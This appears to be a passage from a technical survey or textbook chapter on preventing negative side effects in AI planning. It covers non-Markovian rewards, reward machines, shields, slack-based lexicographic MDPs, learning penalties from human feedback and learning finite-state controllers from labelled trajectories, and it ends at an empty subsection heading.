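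Weld and Etzioni left open the question of quantity. An omelette requires broken eggs, so the user cares about how many the agent breaks, and finding the plan that breaks the fewest might mean examining every possible plan. The puddle rule is also about quantity, but it adds another difficulty. Weld and Etzioni's plans are fixed sequences of actions, which a planner can check from start to finish before the agent moves. A car that doesn't know which puddles it will meet has to decide at each one, and the right decision depends on what it has already done.

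### Turning a rule about the past into an ordinary MDP

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) showed how to plan with such rules when outcomes are uncertain. It expresses rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The operators it uses refer only to the past, such as "at the previous step", "at some time in the past" and "ever since". A designer can then reward a robot for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier.

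Standard planning methods need a reward that depends only on the current state. Bacchus and colleagues therefore label each state with a temporal formula that records what the planner needs to know about the past. They find the labels by working backwards. Suppose the agent is rewarded when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The label on a state where Q is true must show whether P was true two steps earlier, so the label on the preceding state must show whether P was true one step before that state.

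If P and Q are the only facts, there are four original states. Storing two steps of P's history in every state would give 16 labelled states, but 12 are enough, because a state where Q is false earns no reward and needs only one step of history.

Bacchus and colleagues prove that the expanded model is equivalent to the original. The same actions lead to the same ordinary states with the same probabilities, and every history earns the same reward. The best policy for the expanded model is therefore also best for the original problem, and the agent can update its label just by observing ordinary states.

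The amount of extra memory depends on the rule. "G has happened at some point" needs one extra bit, whereas storing whole histories would need more and more memory as the run went on. "P was true exactly n steps ago" needs 2<sup>n</sup> labels, because the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps. In general, the number of labels per state is at most 2<sup>L</sup>, where L is the total length of the formulas.

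### The product MDP

Later work usually keeps the memory in a separate controller and combines it with the original model in a product MDP. Each state of the product is a pair (s, u), where s is an original state and u is a node of the controller. Let L be the labelling function and δ the rule that updates the node. The probability of moving to a new pair after action a is

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

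The environment behaves as before, and what happens in it determines the node. The product has |S| × |U| states, where |S| is the number of original states and |U| is the number of nodes, although the agent may be unable to reach many of these combined states.

### What one bit is worth

Suppose a car meets puddle A on half of its trips and puddle B, which comes later, on every trip. Going fast costs 1 at either puddle. Going slowly costs 4 at A and 2 at B. The user allows at most one fast crossing per trip.

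Without memory, the car has to choose one speed for A and one for B, and use them on every trip.

| Speed at A | Speed at B | Average cost | Trips that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | ½ × 1 + 1 = 1.5 | 50% |
| fast | slow | ½ × 1 + 2 = 2.5 | 0% |
| slow | fast | ½ × 4 + 1 = 3.0 | 0% |
| slow | slow | ½ × 4 + 2 = 4.0 | 0% |

The best policy that always obeys the rule has a cost of 2.5. Choosing speeds at random doesn't help, because a car with some chance of going fast at each puddle will sometimes go fast at both.

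Now give the car a controller with two nodes, "no fast crossing yet" and "one fast crossing". The planner works backwards from the end of the trip:

- At B with no fast crossing yet, the car goes fast, at a cost of 1.
- At B after one fast crossing, it has to go slowly, at a cost of 2.
- At A, going fast leads to a total of 1 + 2 = 3, and going slowly leads to 4 + 1 = 5, so the car goes fast.

A trip with both puddles therefore costs 3 and a trip with only B costs 1, for an average of

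½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.0.

The saving of 0.5 comes from the trips without puddle A, on which the car without memory slows down at B for no reason.

Memory doesn't always help. If the slow crossing costs 2 at A and 4 at B, the best policy is to go slowly at A and fast at B on every trip. This costs ½ × 2 + 1 = 2.0, and a controller cannot improve on it.

### Ways to write the controller

A designer could draw the nodes and arrows by hand, but it is often easier to write a formula and let a program build the controller. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, use logics for runs that come to an end. The simpler one is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTL<sub>f</sub>. It has the operators □, "at every step from now on", and ◇, "at some step from now on". The rule that the robot must close every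 door it opens is

□(open → ◇close).

Unlike the inaction baseline, this rule makes the agent close the door without giving it a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, because the designer has already decided which change the agent should undo.

The second logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDL<sub>f</sub>), adds regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, choices and repetition. It can express any rule that a finite-state controller can check, including some that LTL<sub>f</sub> can't, such as "an even number of puddles". Brafman and colleagues also use it for a robot that needs permission each time it enters a restricted area.

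A program can turn any LDL<sub>f</sub> formula into a controller that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. In the worst case, the number of nodes is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Brafman and colleagues note that the size is usually manageable. The program can also reduce the controller to the smallest one that accepts the same runs. If the designer adds a rule later, the program only has to build and reduce that rule's controller and add it to the existing model.

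In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the designer specifies the controller directly. A reward machine is a finite-state controller that also outputs rewards. It has a set of nodes, a starting node, possibly some final nodes, a rule for moving between nodes and a reward function for each node. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations and breaking them. The machine starts at a node for "no coffee yet" and moves to a second node when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns a reward of 1 and the run ends. If it breaks a decoration at any point, the run ends with no reward.

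This reward makes a clean delivery better than a careless one, but it doesn't forbid breakage. If every route to the office crossed a decoration, the robot would earn nothing whatever it did, so it would have no reason to avoid breaking one. The designer would have to add a negative reward for breakage.

Reward machines also make learning faster. Most learning agents see only the reward at each step, but an agent with a reward machine can see the machine itself. When the car drives through puddle B, the agent can work out what would have happened from each node, so it learns about both cases from one crossing.

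Some papers use "controller" more broadly, for a machine that chooses the actions as well as remembering the past. In *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020), the controller uses its current node and an observation to pick the next node and the next action, possibly at random. The paper is about agents that cannot observe the state directly. A car with a poor puddle detector is such an agent, since it may not know whether its last crossing splashed anyone. One bit of memory is then not enough, and the best policy may need infinite memory, because the exact probability of each possible past can matter. Ahmadi and colleagues start with a small controller and add nodes to raise the probability of satisfying the rule, and the user can stop the process at any time.

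### Shields

A reward or penalty gives the agent a reason to follow a rule, while a shield blocks any action that would break one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can either list the safe actions for the agent before each choice, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield restricts the agent only when an action could lead to a violation, and it works both during and after training.

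Shields enforce safety rules, which in the technical sense are rules whose violation is final as soon as it happens. "At most one fast crossing" is a safety rule because nothing the car does later can undo a second fast crossing. "Close the door at some point" would be a safety rule only if it had a deadline, because without one the agent could always still close the door later.

A shield often has to act well before a violation would occur. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. They compute the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. The shield allows only actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. This requires a model of the environment, which can be coarse but has to include everything the real environment could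 do, or the guarantee fails.

Computing this in advance for every state and action can take a lot of time and memory. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that runs alongside the agent and examines only the states the agent could soon reach. For each action, it computes the highest probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps. If k is too small, the shield can detect a danger too late. With k = 5, for example, it won't detect a cliff in time if the car needs ten steps to avoid it.

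Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded FOND*, compared three ways of giving a shield to a planner. They wrote each shield as a formula about the past that has to be true at every step. With f for "fast through a puddle", Y for "at the previous step" and O for "now or at some time in the past", the puddle rule is

¬(f ∧ Y O f).

One of their own rules was that a cleaning robot could not leave a room until it had cleaned all of it. They tested 56 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each.

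| How the planner handles the shield | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| As part of the goal, which it checks at the end of the plan | 31 |
| By allowing no further actions after a violation | 52 |
| By ruling out beforehand any action that could cause a violation | 47 |

The first method wastes time because the planner keeps extending plans that have already broken the rule. The third examines the fewest plans, but each step of the search took longer because it added up to about 17,000 auxiliary definitions to a problem, compared with an average of 41 for the second. All three produce plans that obey the rule, but the second considers violations during the search. An agent that acts while it is still planning therefore needs the third, because it can't undo an action in the real world.

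### A penalty, a constraint and a shield on the same road

The two-puddle example shows how these methods differ. The costs in this table are driving costs and do not include penalties.

| Method | Memory | Average cost | Trips that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty above 1 for going fast at B | none | 2.5 | 0% |
| At most one fast crossing per trip on average | none | 2.0 | 25% |
| Penalty below 1 for a second fast crossing | one bit | 1.5 | 50% |
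| Penalty above 1 for a second fast crossing | one bit | 2.0 | 0% |
| At most 10% of trips may break the rule | one bit | 1.9 | 10% |
| Shield | one bit | 2.0 | 0% |

In the second row, the car always goes fast at A and tosses a coin to pick its speed at B. It averages one fast crossing per trip and has the same cost as the car with the one-bit controller, but it goes fast at both puddles on a quarter of its trips. Adding a bit of memory would not fix this by itself, because the constraint would still be on the wrong quantity. In the fifth row, the constraint is on the share of trips that break the rule, which the planner can calculate only if it has the controller.

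The penalty in the fourth row does as well as the shield, but only while the costs stay the same. Suppose the penalty is 2 and a slow crossing at B now costs 5. On a trip with both puddles, obeying the rule costs at least 5 (slow at A and fast at B), while going fast twice costs 2 plus the penalty, or 4, so the car breaks the rule. A shield would still prevent the second fast crossing.

Whether the user wants that depends on the rule. If a second splash is merely unpleasant, the time saved may justify it on some trips, and a penalty lets the car make that trade-off. A shield would make the car slow down even with a badly injured passenger on board.

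A shield also doesn't guarantee a low average cost. If the car always tries to go fast and the shield corrects it, its average cost in the original example is 2.0, the best possible. If we swap the costs of the slow crossings, to 2 at A and 4 at B, the same car goes fast at A and then has to cross slowly at B. Its average cost is ½ × (1 + 4) + ½ × 1 = 3.0, whereas a car that plans ahead averages 2.0.

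### When a Markovian reward is enough

A controller makes the model larger, so a designer would like to know whether a task needs one. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward, whether the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. In one example, an agent with two states and two actions should use each action in exactly one state, much like a user who wants exactly one fast crossing. Any Markovian reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two policies optimal. Some tasks remain impossible to express even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions.

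However, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable Markovian reward exists, and finds one if it does. A designer can therefore run this check before adding a controller. The answer applies only to the environments checked. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

These results assume a fixed set of states, but adding a controller changes that set. For the grid task "always move in the same direction", a controller needs only five nodes, however long the run: one for "not moved yet" and one for each of the four directions. The designer can then penalise any move that differs from the first.

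Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for three other classes of task: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does happen.

### Does the agent carry on after a violation?

The puddle counter at the start had three nodes, while the controller in the worked example has two. The third node, "two or more", records that the car has already broken the rule, so it is needed only if the car can break the rule and keep driving. Two nodes are enough if a shield prevents the second fast crossing or if that crossing ends the trip.

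*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) discusses this point for agents that have to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. The model needs a bit for "already violated" if an agent can pass through the forbidden area and continue to the goal, but not if entering the area ends the run. Ending the run removes only the need to remember a violation, so the car still has to remember its first fast crossing, which is allowed.

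Omidi and colleagues also show that an agent may need memory even when a violation ends the run, if the user limits the probability of a violation. Suppose an agent can either wait, which is safe, or try for the goal. Each attempt has a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 9% chance of reaching the goal and a 1% chance of disaster. An agent that keeps trying has a 90% chance of eventually reaching the goal and a 10% chance of disaster, which is too high if the user accepts only a 9% risk.

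Without memory, the agent must use the same probabilities of trying and waiting at every step. Trying less often only delays the outcome, so any chance of trying eventually carries a 10% risk of disaster, which is over the limit. The agent can therefore only wait, and it never reaches the goal. With one bit of memory, it can decide at random, once at the start, whether to keep trying (90%) or wait forever (10%). Its risk of disaster is 0.9 × 10% = 9%, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 90% = 81%. Omidi and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

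The gap was much smaller in their simulation of a ship that could head for a port in strong wind or anchor safely in shallow water. When the required probability of staying safe was 93.2%, a policy with one bit of memory reached the port 16.0% of the time, compared with 13.8% for a policy without memory built from the same calculation. At some other safety levels, the two did equally well.

### Harms that nobody has foreseen

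All of these methods need a rule written in advance, and nobody can write one against a harm they have not foreseen. Weld and Etzioni's agent protects files because somebody thought about backups. But if the agent copies every file to tape before deleting the original, it could fill the tape and leave no room for the next backup, and no condition forbids that.

Forbidding the agent to change any fact would cover everything, but the agent could then do nothing. A blanket "restore" condition is more workable because the goal takes priority over it. But it amounts to using the starting state as a baseline, so the agent would interfere again as soon as anything else could change.

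A designer has to anticipate both the relevant facts and the pattern that makes them harmful. For the puddles, the fact is "fast through a puddle" and the pattern is "more than once per trip". People often can't describe the pattern in advance but can recognise a bad trip afterwards. Their judgements of past trips can be enough to learn the pattern, as when a controller is learned from labelled trajectories. The facts are harder to supply this way. If the labelling function doesn't record puddles or anything that goes with them, the labels don't distinguish a splashed trip from a dry one, and the controller can't learn the difference from any number of examples.

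## The box and the rug: learning a penalty for each action

People can often recognise harm, and the simplest way to use their judgement is to ask them about one action at a time. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) presents a method based on this idea, which their 2022 paper expands. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything it needs for the task, but not the fact that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot therefore takes the shortest route, which crosses the rug.

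The method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback about the side effects of its actions.
2. It fits a model to the feedback, which predicts a penalty for every state and action, including those nobody has commented on.
3. It plans again with the predicted penalties, giving the task priority over the side effects.

The method is for tolerable Markovian side effects, such as a dirty rug, that happen every time the robot takes a certain action in a certain state. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the order of priorities may have to change for dangerous side effects.

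### The task first, side effects second

The third step uses a lexicographic MDP, an MDP with several reward functions in strict order of priority. Dictionary order works the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The robot's original reward for pushing the box comes first, and the learned penalty comes second.

Impact-penalty methods such as relative reachability combine the task reward and the penalty with a weight β, which is awkward when the reward measures time and the penalty measures the cost of cleaning a rug. Keeping them separate avoids the need for a common unit and leaves the tested task reward unchanged.

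Under strict priority, though, the robot could use the penalty only to choose between equally fast routes. The user therefore sets a slack δ, the largest loss of expected task reward that the robot may accept to reduce side effects. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the shortest route around the rug takes 24, the robot needs a slack of 4 steps to keep the rug clean (ignoring discounting).

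The planner applies the slack by restricting the robot's actions in each state. Let Q<sub>1</sub>(s, a) be the expected total task reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then does as well as it can on the task. The robot may choose only from

A<sub>2</sub>(s) = {a : max<sub>a′</sub> Q<sub>1</sub>(s, a′) − Q<sub>1</sub>(s, a) ≤ η}, with η = (1 − γ)δ

and among these actions the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty. The factor 1 − γ spreads the slack over the whole run. Each step loses at most η, so the total discounted loss is at most

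η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ.

This guarantees that the robot never exceeds the slack, but makes the rule very cautious. With γ = 0.95, η is only a twentieth of δ. Suppose driving slowly through a puddle loses 1 compared with driving fast. The car may then slow down only if the slack is at least 20, even if the trip has just one puddle and the total loss would be 1, because the car can't carry over unused allowance from steps where it lost nothing.

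### Finding the least slack

A user may not know how much slack to grant. Once the robot knows which actions cause side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues' algorithm calculates the least slack that avoids them altogether:

1. Find the best policy for the task alone and record its expected reward from the starting state.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect.
3. Find the best policy with the remaining actions. If the robot can still complete the task, the slack is the difference between the two expected rewards. If it can't, the algorithm returns infinity, which means the side effect is unavoidable.

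For the rug, this gives 24 − 20 = 4. No smaller slack could work, because it would exclude even the fastest clean route.

However, the proof compares whole trips, while the planner restricts single steps. If a trip begins at its only puddle, the algorithm returns a slack of 1, but the formula for A<sub>2</sub>(s) permits the slow crossing only with a slack of 20. The planner still prevented many side effects in the 2022 experiments, which used the algorithm's slack with γ = 0.95, so it presumably applied the allowance less strictly than the formula suggests.

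A user might prefer less slack than it takes to prevent all side effects. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a slack of 25% of the task's expected value leaves a penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. The algorithm returns 50%, although the user might accept the penalty of 3 to save time. A weighted penalty would make this trade-off automatically, whereas the lexicographic planner uses as much slack as it needs to reduce harm even slightly. Users can overrule the algorithm, and Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing them the results of several slack values so that they can pick one.

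### What users say they will tolerate

Slack makes sense only if people will accept slower service in return for less harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, surveyed people about this trade-off on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire, invited 300 of them, all over 30, to the main survey, and analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

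| Side effect | Respondents willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| The robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 77% |
| The car drives fast through potholes, giving a bumpy ride | 88% |
| The car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average tolerance was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. About half the respondents said side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Others (34% for the robot and 43% for the car) said their trust might suffer if the side effects didn't decrease over time. In the talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021), which covers the same survey, Saisubramanian reports that people were also generally willing to accept a longer route, especially in a car.

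These answers support allowing slack but don't help much with setting the amount, since a willingness to take a longer route could mean one extra minute or twenty. All three side effects also fall on the person who owns or uses the machine. A passenger who tolerates a bumpy ride gives up their own comfort, but when the car splashes pedestrians, the passenger saves time and other people get wet. The survey doesn't show how much delay people would accept to protect strangers.

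### What each kind of feedback reveals

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways for the robot to learn about side effects. In the simplest, the robot picks a state and action at random and a person gives the exact penalty. Few people could give an exact penalty for dirtying a rug, so most of the other methods ask only whether an action is acceptable. The robot then records a penalty of zero for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty for all others. The experiments set this fixed penalty to that of the worst side effect.

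| Feedback | What the robot receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for a random state and action | people can rarely give exact figures |
| Strict approval | disapproval of every harmful action it asks about | treats mild harm as severe |
| Lenient approval | disapproval of severely harmful actions only | treats mild harm as no harm |
| Corrections | a better action whenever a person watching stops it | assumes that every other action in that state is harmful |
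| Demonstrations | complete runs of the task by a person | assumes that its own plan was harmful wherever the person did something else |
| Exploration | the exact penalty for each action it tries | stays close to its usual route |

Corrections and demonstrations can teach the robot things that aren't true. If a person demonstrates a route to the left of a table for no particular reason and the robot had planned to go right, the robot wrongly learns that going right does harm. Demonstrations also teach it nothing about places the person never visits. Corrections are more relevant because they apply to the robot's own route, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time.

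With approval, the person judges single actions from random places, without seeing what the robot is trying to do. With exploration, the robot follows its usual policy but takes a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 in the three versions tested. No person has to watch, but exploring on a real road would be dangerous. A simulator avoids that danger, but a designer has to program the penalties into it and so must know about the harm in advance.

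The robot generalises from the feedback with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model's inputs are features of the state rather than map coordinates. In the box example, these features are the type of floor and whether the robot is pushing the box. The robot can therefore apply what it has learned about one rug to a rug in a different room.

### Results for avoidable and unavoidable side effects

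The experiments used five box-pushing maps and five driving maps, each a grid of 15 by 15 squares. A severe side effect had a penalty of 10 and a mild one a penalty of 5. Severity depended on the type of floor for the box, and on whether pedestrians were near the puddle for the car. The robot could make up to 7,000 queries, and each result was an average over 100 runs.

When the side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty within 500 queries. This was fairly easy in both tasks, because one has only six combinations of floor type and pushing state, and the other has at most eight combinations of speed, puddles and pedestrians. Lenient approval did worse because the robot never learned about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more didn't always help. They contained too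 few examples of harm, and sometimes the person's safe action would have exceeded the robot's slack. All three versions of exploration worked about equally well. They covered the smallest part of the map, but it was the area around the robot's usual route, where the information was most useful.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a modified form of relative reachability, which measured deviation with a model of side effects learned from random queries. It performed poorly with the learned model at every budget, but with a perfect model it sometimes came close to the best possible result. We can infer little about the original method from these results, because it is meant for cases where nobody has identified the harm.

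To test unavoidable side effects, they used box-pushing maps on which every route to the goal crossed a harmful surface. The algorithm returns infinity on such maps, so they set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, which had typically been enough when side effects were avoidable. Most methods performed much as before, and demonstrations now matched the others. Strict approval did worse because it doesn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm, which matters when the robot has to do some harm. Suppose one route crosses three mildly harmful squares, for a true penalty of 15, and another crosses two severely harmful ones, for a penalty of 20. Strict approval counts every harmful square as 10, so the totals become 30 and 20 and the robot takes the worse route. Feedback can't remove an unavoidable side effect, but a person could change the room, for example by covering the rug.

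Saisubramanian and colleagues found that varying the slack from 40% to 100% of the algorithm's value on the avoidable problems had a modest effect. More slack generally meant fewer side effects, and the cost of the task changed very little.

### Choosing what to ask

Since each kind of feedback has a different weakness, a robot could do better by combining them. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what form. The robot groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. It then picks a form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for forms it has rarely used.

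The seven forms include rankings of two actions, the direction of a person's gaze, and versions of approval and corrections in which the person also says how severe the harm is. The last two address the main weakness of strict approval. In four simulated tasks, the adaptive method matched or outperformed the alternatives, such as always using the form that takes the least effort to give.

The order of the questions also mattered. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box past hazards, but after them when it had to get past vases. A designer would be unlikely to know this in advance, which is a good reason to let the robot adapt.

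The adaptive method replaces the lexicographic order with a weighted sum of task reward and penalty, so the user can no longer limit the loss on the task. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on the task as small, but their figures show quite large increases in cost:

| Task | Cost with no feedback | Cost with adaptive queries | Cost with perfect knowledge of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
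| City navigation | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Pushing a box | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

The robot took 75% longer to get past the vases than it did with no feedback, and even with perfect knowledge it would have taken about 50% longer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user, who can indicate this by setting the slack.

These tests simulated a person who always answered correctly and at once. Real people differ in ways that affect the choice of feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that a system asked for with feedback that people volunteered while working with robots. Asking produced more responses, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.2, with no clear difference in mental effort. But the volunteered feedback was a far better guide to how safe people felt. A budget that counts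 only queries doesn't account for this difference, which gives some reason to prefer corrections, where the person decides when to step in.

Demonstrations might also improve if the person knew what to demonstrate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm identifies which feature of the scene it is unsure about, such as a nearby person or a laptop on the table, and names it before asking for a demonstration. This could help people demonstrate the states the robot most needs to learn about, which they otherwise leave out.

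### When the robot's state leaves out the cause

All of this assumes that the robot's state contains whatever makes an action harmful. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) explicitly assumes that side effects correlate with features in the state. This is why the robot did worse in the 2022 experiments that left out the floor type or the puddles.

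Suppose a fifth of the floor is rug, pushing the box on the rug has a penalty of 10, and the robot knows only whether it is pushing the box. Its feedback gives a penalty of 10 for some pushes and zero for others, so its best prediction is the average, 2 for every push. To minimise the total penalty, it pushes the box as few times as possible by taking the shortest route, straight across the rug. More feedback would only make the estimate of 2 more precise. Similarly, a car that knows only its speed learns an average penalty for driving fast, so it slows down wherever the slack allows, whether or not there is a puddle.

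A robot may also lack information about what other robots are doing. In an example from *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024), one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without bothering anybody, but several doing so at once block the way for people. Each robot first plans its task separately, without information about the joint harm. A central monitor, which has a model of the harm, then calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots. Each robot plans again, with reducing its share of the penalty as its second priority.

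To divide the penalty, the monitor asks how much lower it could have been if one robot had done something different and the others had not. Let R<sub>N</sub>(s) be the joint penalty in the current state s and R<sub>max</sub> the highest joint penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i gets the score

b<sub>i</sub>(s) = ½ (R<sub>max</sub> + R<sub>N</sub>(s) − min<sub>s′</sub> R<sub>N</sub>(s′))

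where s′ ranges over the reachable states that differ from s only in relevant features that robot i controls, such as the size of its shelf. The robot's share of the blame is then

B<sub>i</sub>(s) = R<sub>N</sub>(s) · b<sub>i</sub>(s) / Σ<sub>j</sub> b<sub>j</sub>(s).

Suppose the highest possible joint penalty is 10 and the current one is 8. Robot A has a large shelf; if it had a small one, the joint penalty would be 2. Robot B has a small shelf; if it had a large one, the joint penalty would be 10. A's score is ½ (10 + 8 − 2) = 8 and B's is ½ (10 + 8 − 10) = 4. The current penalty is split in proportion to these scores, so A gets 5.3 units and B gets 2.7, a third of the total, even though B already has the better shelf.

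Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in three simulated settings with up to 100 robots. It led to less harm than the other ways of assigning penalties, even when only the most-blamed half of the robots changed their plans. In a test with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some harm was unavoidable, the share of harmful states fell from 40.3% to 10.3%. With an adapted version of the *Be Considerate* reward, the share was 46.8%, slightly worse than with no method.

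The division has a drawback, though. In the warehouse tests, a robot's own state includes its position and its shelf but not what else is in the corridor. It therefore learns the same penalty for carrying a large shelf there whether the corridor is crowded or empty, much as the penalty for pushing a box was the same on and off the rug.

### When the penalty is not a sum

For the puddle rule, the missing fact is whether the car has already crossed a puddle fast on this trip. In the earlier two-puddle example, the car meets puddle A on half of its trips and puddle B on every trip, and the passenger allows one fast crossing per trip. Suppose the car learns from corrections, starting with its usual policy of driving fast. The passenger never objects at A. At B, the passenger stops the car on the trips that included A and says nothing on the others. The car therefore records a penalty of 10 for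 driving fast at B on half of its trips and zero on the other half, and predicts the average, 5. With enough slack, it slows down at B on every trip, including those where B is the only puddle. This is the best policy that obeys the rule without memory, but it is slower on average than driving with one bit of memory.

Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the penalty for a trajectory is not the sum of the penalties for its actions, and they leave this case to future work. Srivastava and colleagues later compared a penalty of this kind with their learned controller.

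The difficulty is in the penalty model, not in the feedback people can give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines ratings and comparisons as judgements of whole trajectories. A passenger can rate a trip as unacceptable without identifying which crossing made it so, and in the two-puddle example there may be no single crossing to blame.

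## Learning a finite-state controller from labelled trajectories

In controller-assisted safe planning, a method developed by Srivastava and colleagues, people sort complete trajectories into categories, such as no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. A finite-state controller learns from these labels to predict the category of new trajectories, and a planner uses the controller to avoid side effects.

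Every trajectory belongs to exactly one category, usually the category of its worst side effect. Nobody could list every possible trip with, say, at least three fast crossings, so the controller has to generalise from examples.

### The parts of the controller

- **Propositions** are high-level facts that are true or false at each step. For the car, they are "puddle with pedestrians nearby", "puddle without pedestrians", "high speed" and "goal reached".
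- The **labelling function** turns each step into an observation σ, which lists the propositions that are true.
- The **nodes** include a start node u<sub>s</sub>, to which the controller never returns, and a terminal node u<sub>⊥</sub>, which it never leaves.
- The **transition probability** δ(n | m, σ) is the chance of moving from node m to node n on observation σ.
- The **output probability** ω(c | m, σ) is the chance of category c when observation σ moves the controller from node m to the terminal node.

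The controller outputs only an empty symbol until the trip ends, because later steps could change the category. For a Markovian side effect, it can output a category at every step.

The transitions between nodes are deterministic in a hand-written counter but probabilistic in this controller. This helps with learning because an algorithm can adjust a probability in small steps, such as from 0.6 to 0.7, while it can only redirect a deterministic transition entirely from one node to another.

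### One trip, step by step

In the driving experiments, a trip is severe if the car drives fast through even one puddle with pedestrians nearby. It is mild if the car drives fast through other puddles for more than 25% of its route. Two nodes between the start and the end are enough to recognise a severe trip:

| Step | What the car does | True propositions | Node afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
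| 1 | drives fast on a dry road | high speed | nobody splashed | empty |
| 2 | drives fast through a puddle beside pedestrians | puddle with pedestrians, high speed | somebody splashed | empty |
| 3 | drives slowly through a puddle with nobody near | puddle without pedestrians | somebody splashed | empty |
| 4 | drives fast on a dry road and arrives | high speed, goal reached | terminal | severe |

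If the car had slowed down at step 2, the controller would have stayed at "nobody splashed". The observation at step 4 would have been the same, but the output would have been "no side effect".

A single step determines whether a trip is severe, so the rule's severe category describes a Markovian side effect. Only the mild category depends on how often something happens.

### Fitting nodes that nobody has seen

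For each training trip, the algorithm has the observations, the category, and the controller's first and last nodes, which are always the start node and the terminal node. The nodes in between are hidden variables, because there was no controller when the car made the trip.

The visited nodes and the transition probabilities are both unknown, but each can be estimated from the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with missing data, starts from random probabilities and uses them to work out which nodes each trip probably visited. It then re-estimates each transition probability by counting moves, weighted by how probable they are, and repeats the two steps.

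The first calculation uses a forward and a backward pass over each trip. The forward pass finds the probability of being at node n after the observations so far:

μ<sub>n</sub>(t+1) = Σ<sub>m</sub> μ<sub>m</sub>(t) · δ(n | m, σ<sub>t+1</sub>)

The backward pass finds the probability that a controller at node m will finish the trip on time and with the correct category c. If T is the last step, it begins with

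β<sub>m</sub>(T−1) = δ(u<sub>⊥</sub> | m, σ<sub>T</sub>) · ω(c | m, σ<sub>T</sub>)

and works back through

β<sub>m</sub>(t) = Σ<sub>n</sub> δ(n | m, σ<sub>t+1</sub>) · β<sub>n</sub>(t+1).

The probability that the controller was at node m at time t, given the whole trip and its category, is μ<sub>m</sub>(t) · β<sub>m</sub>(t) divided by the sum of these products over all nodes. The probability of a move from m to n is proportional to μ<sub>m</sub>(t) · δ(n | m, σ<sub>t+1</sub>) · β<sub>n</sub>(t+1).

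Adding these probabilities over all steps and trips gives expected counts, which need not be whole numbers. The second calculation turns the counts into new probabilities:

- The new δ(n | m, σ) is the expected number of moves from m to n on σ, divided by the expected number of times that σ arrived at node m.
- The new ω(c | m, σ) is the expected number of category-c trips that ended from m on σ, divided by the expected number of all trips that did so.

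### One update with numbers

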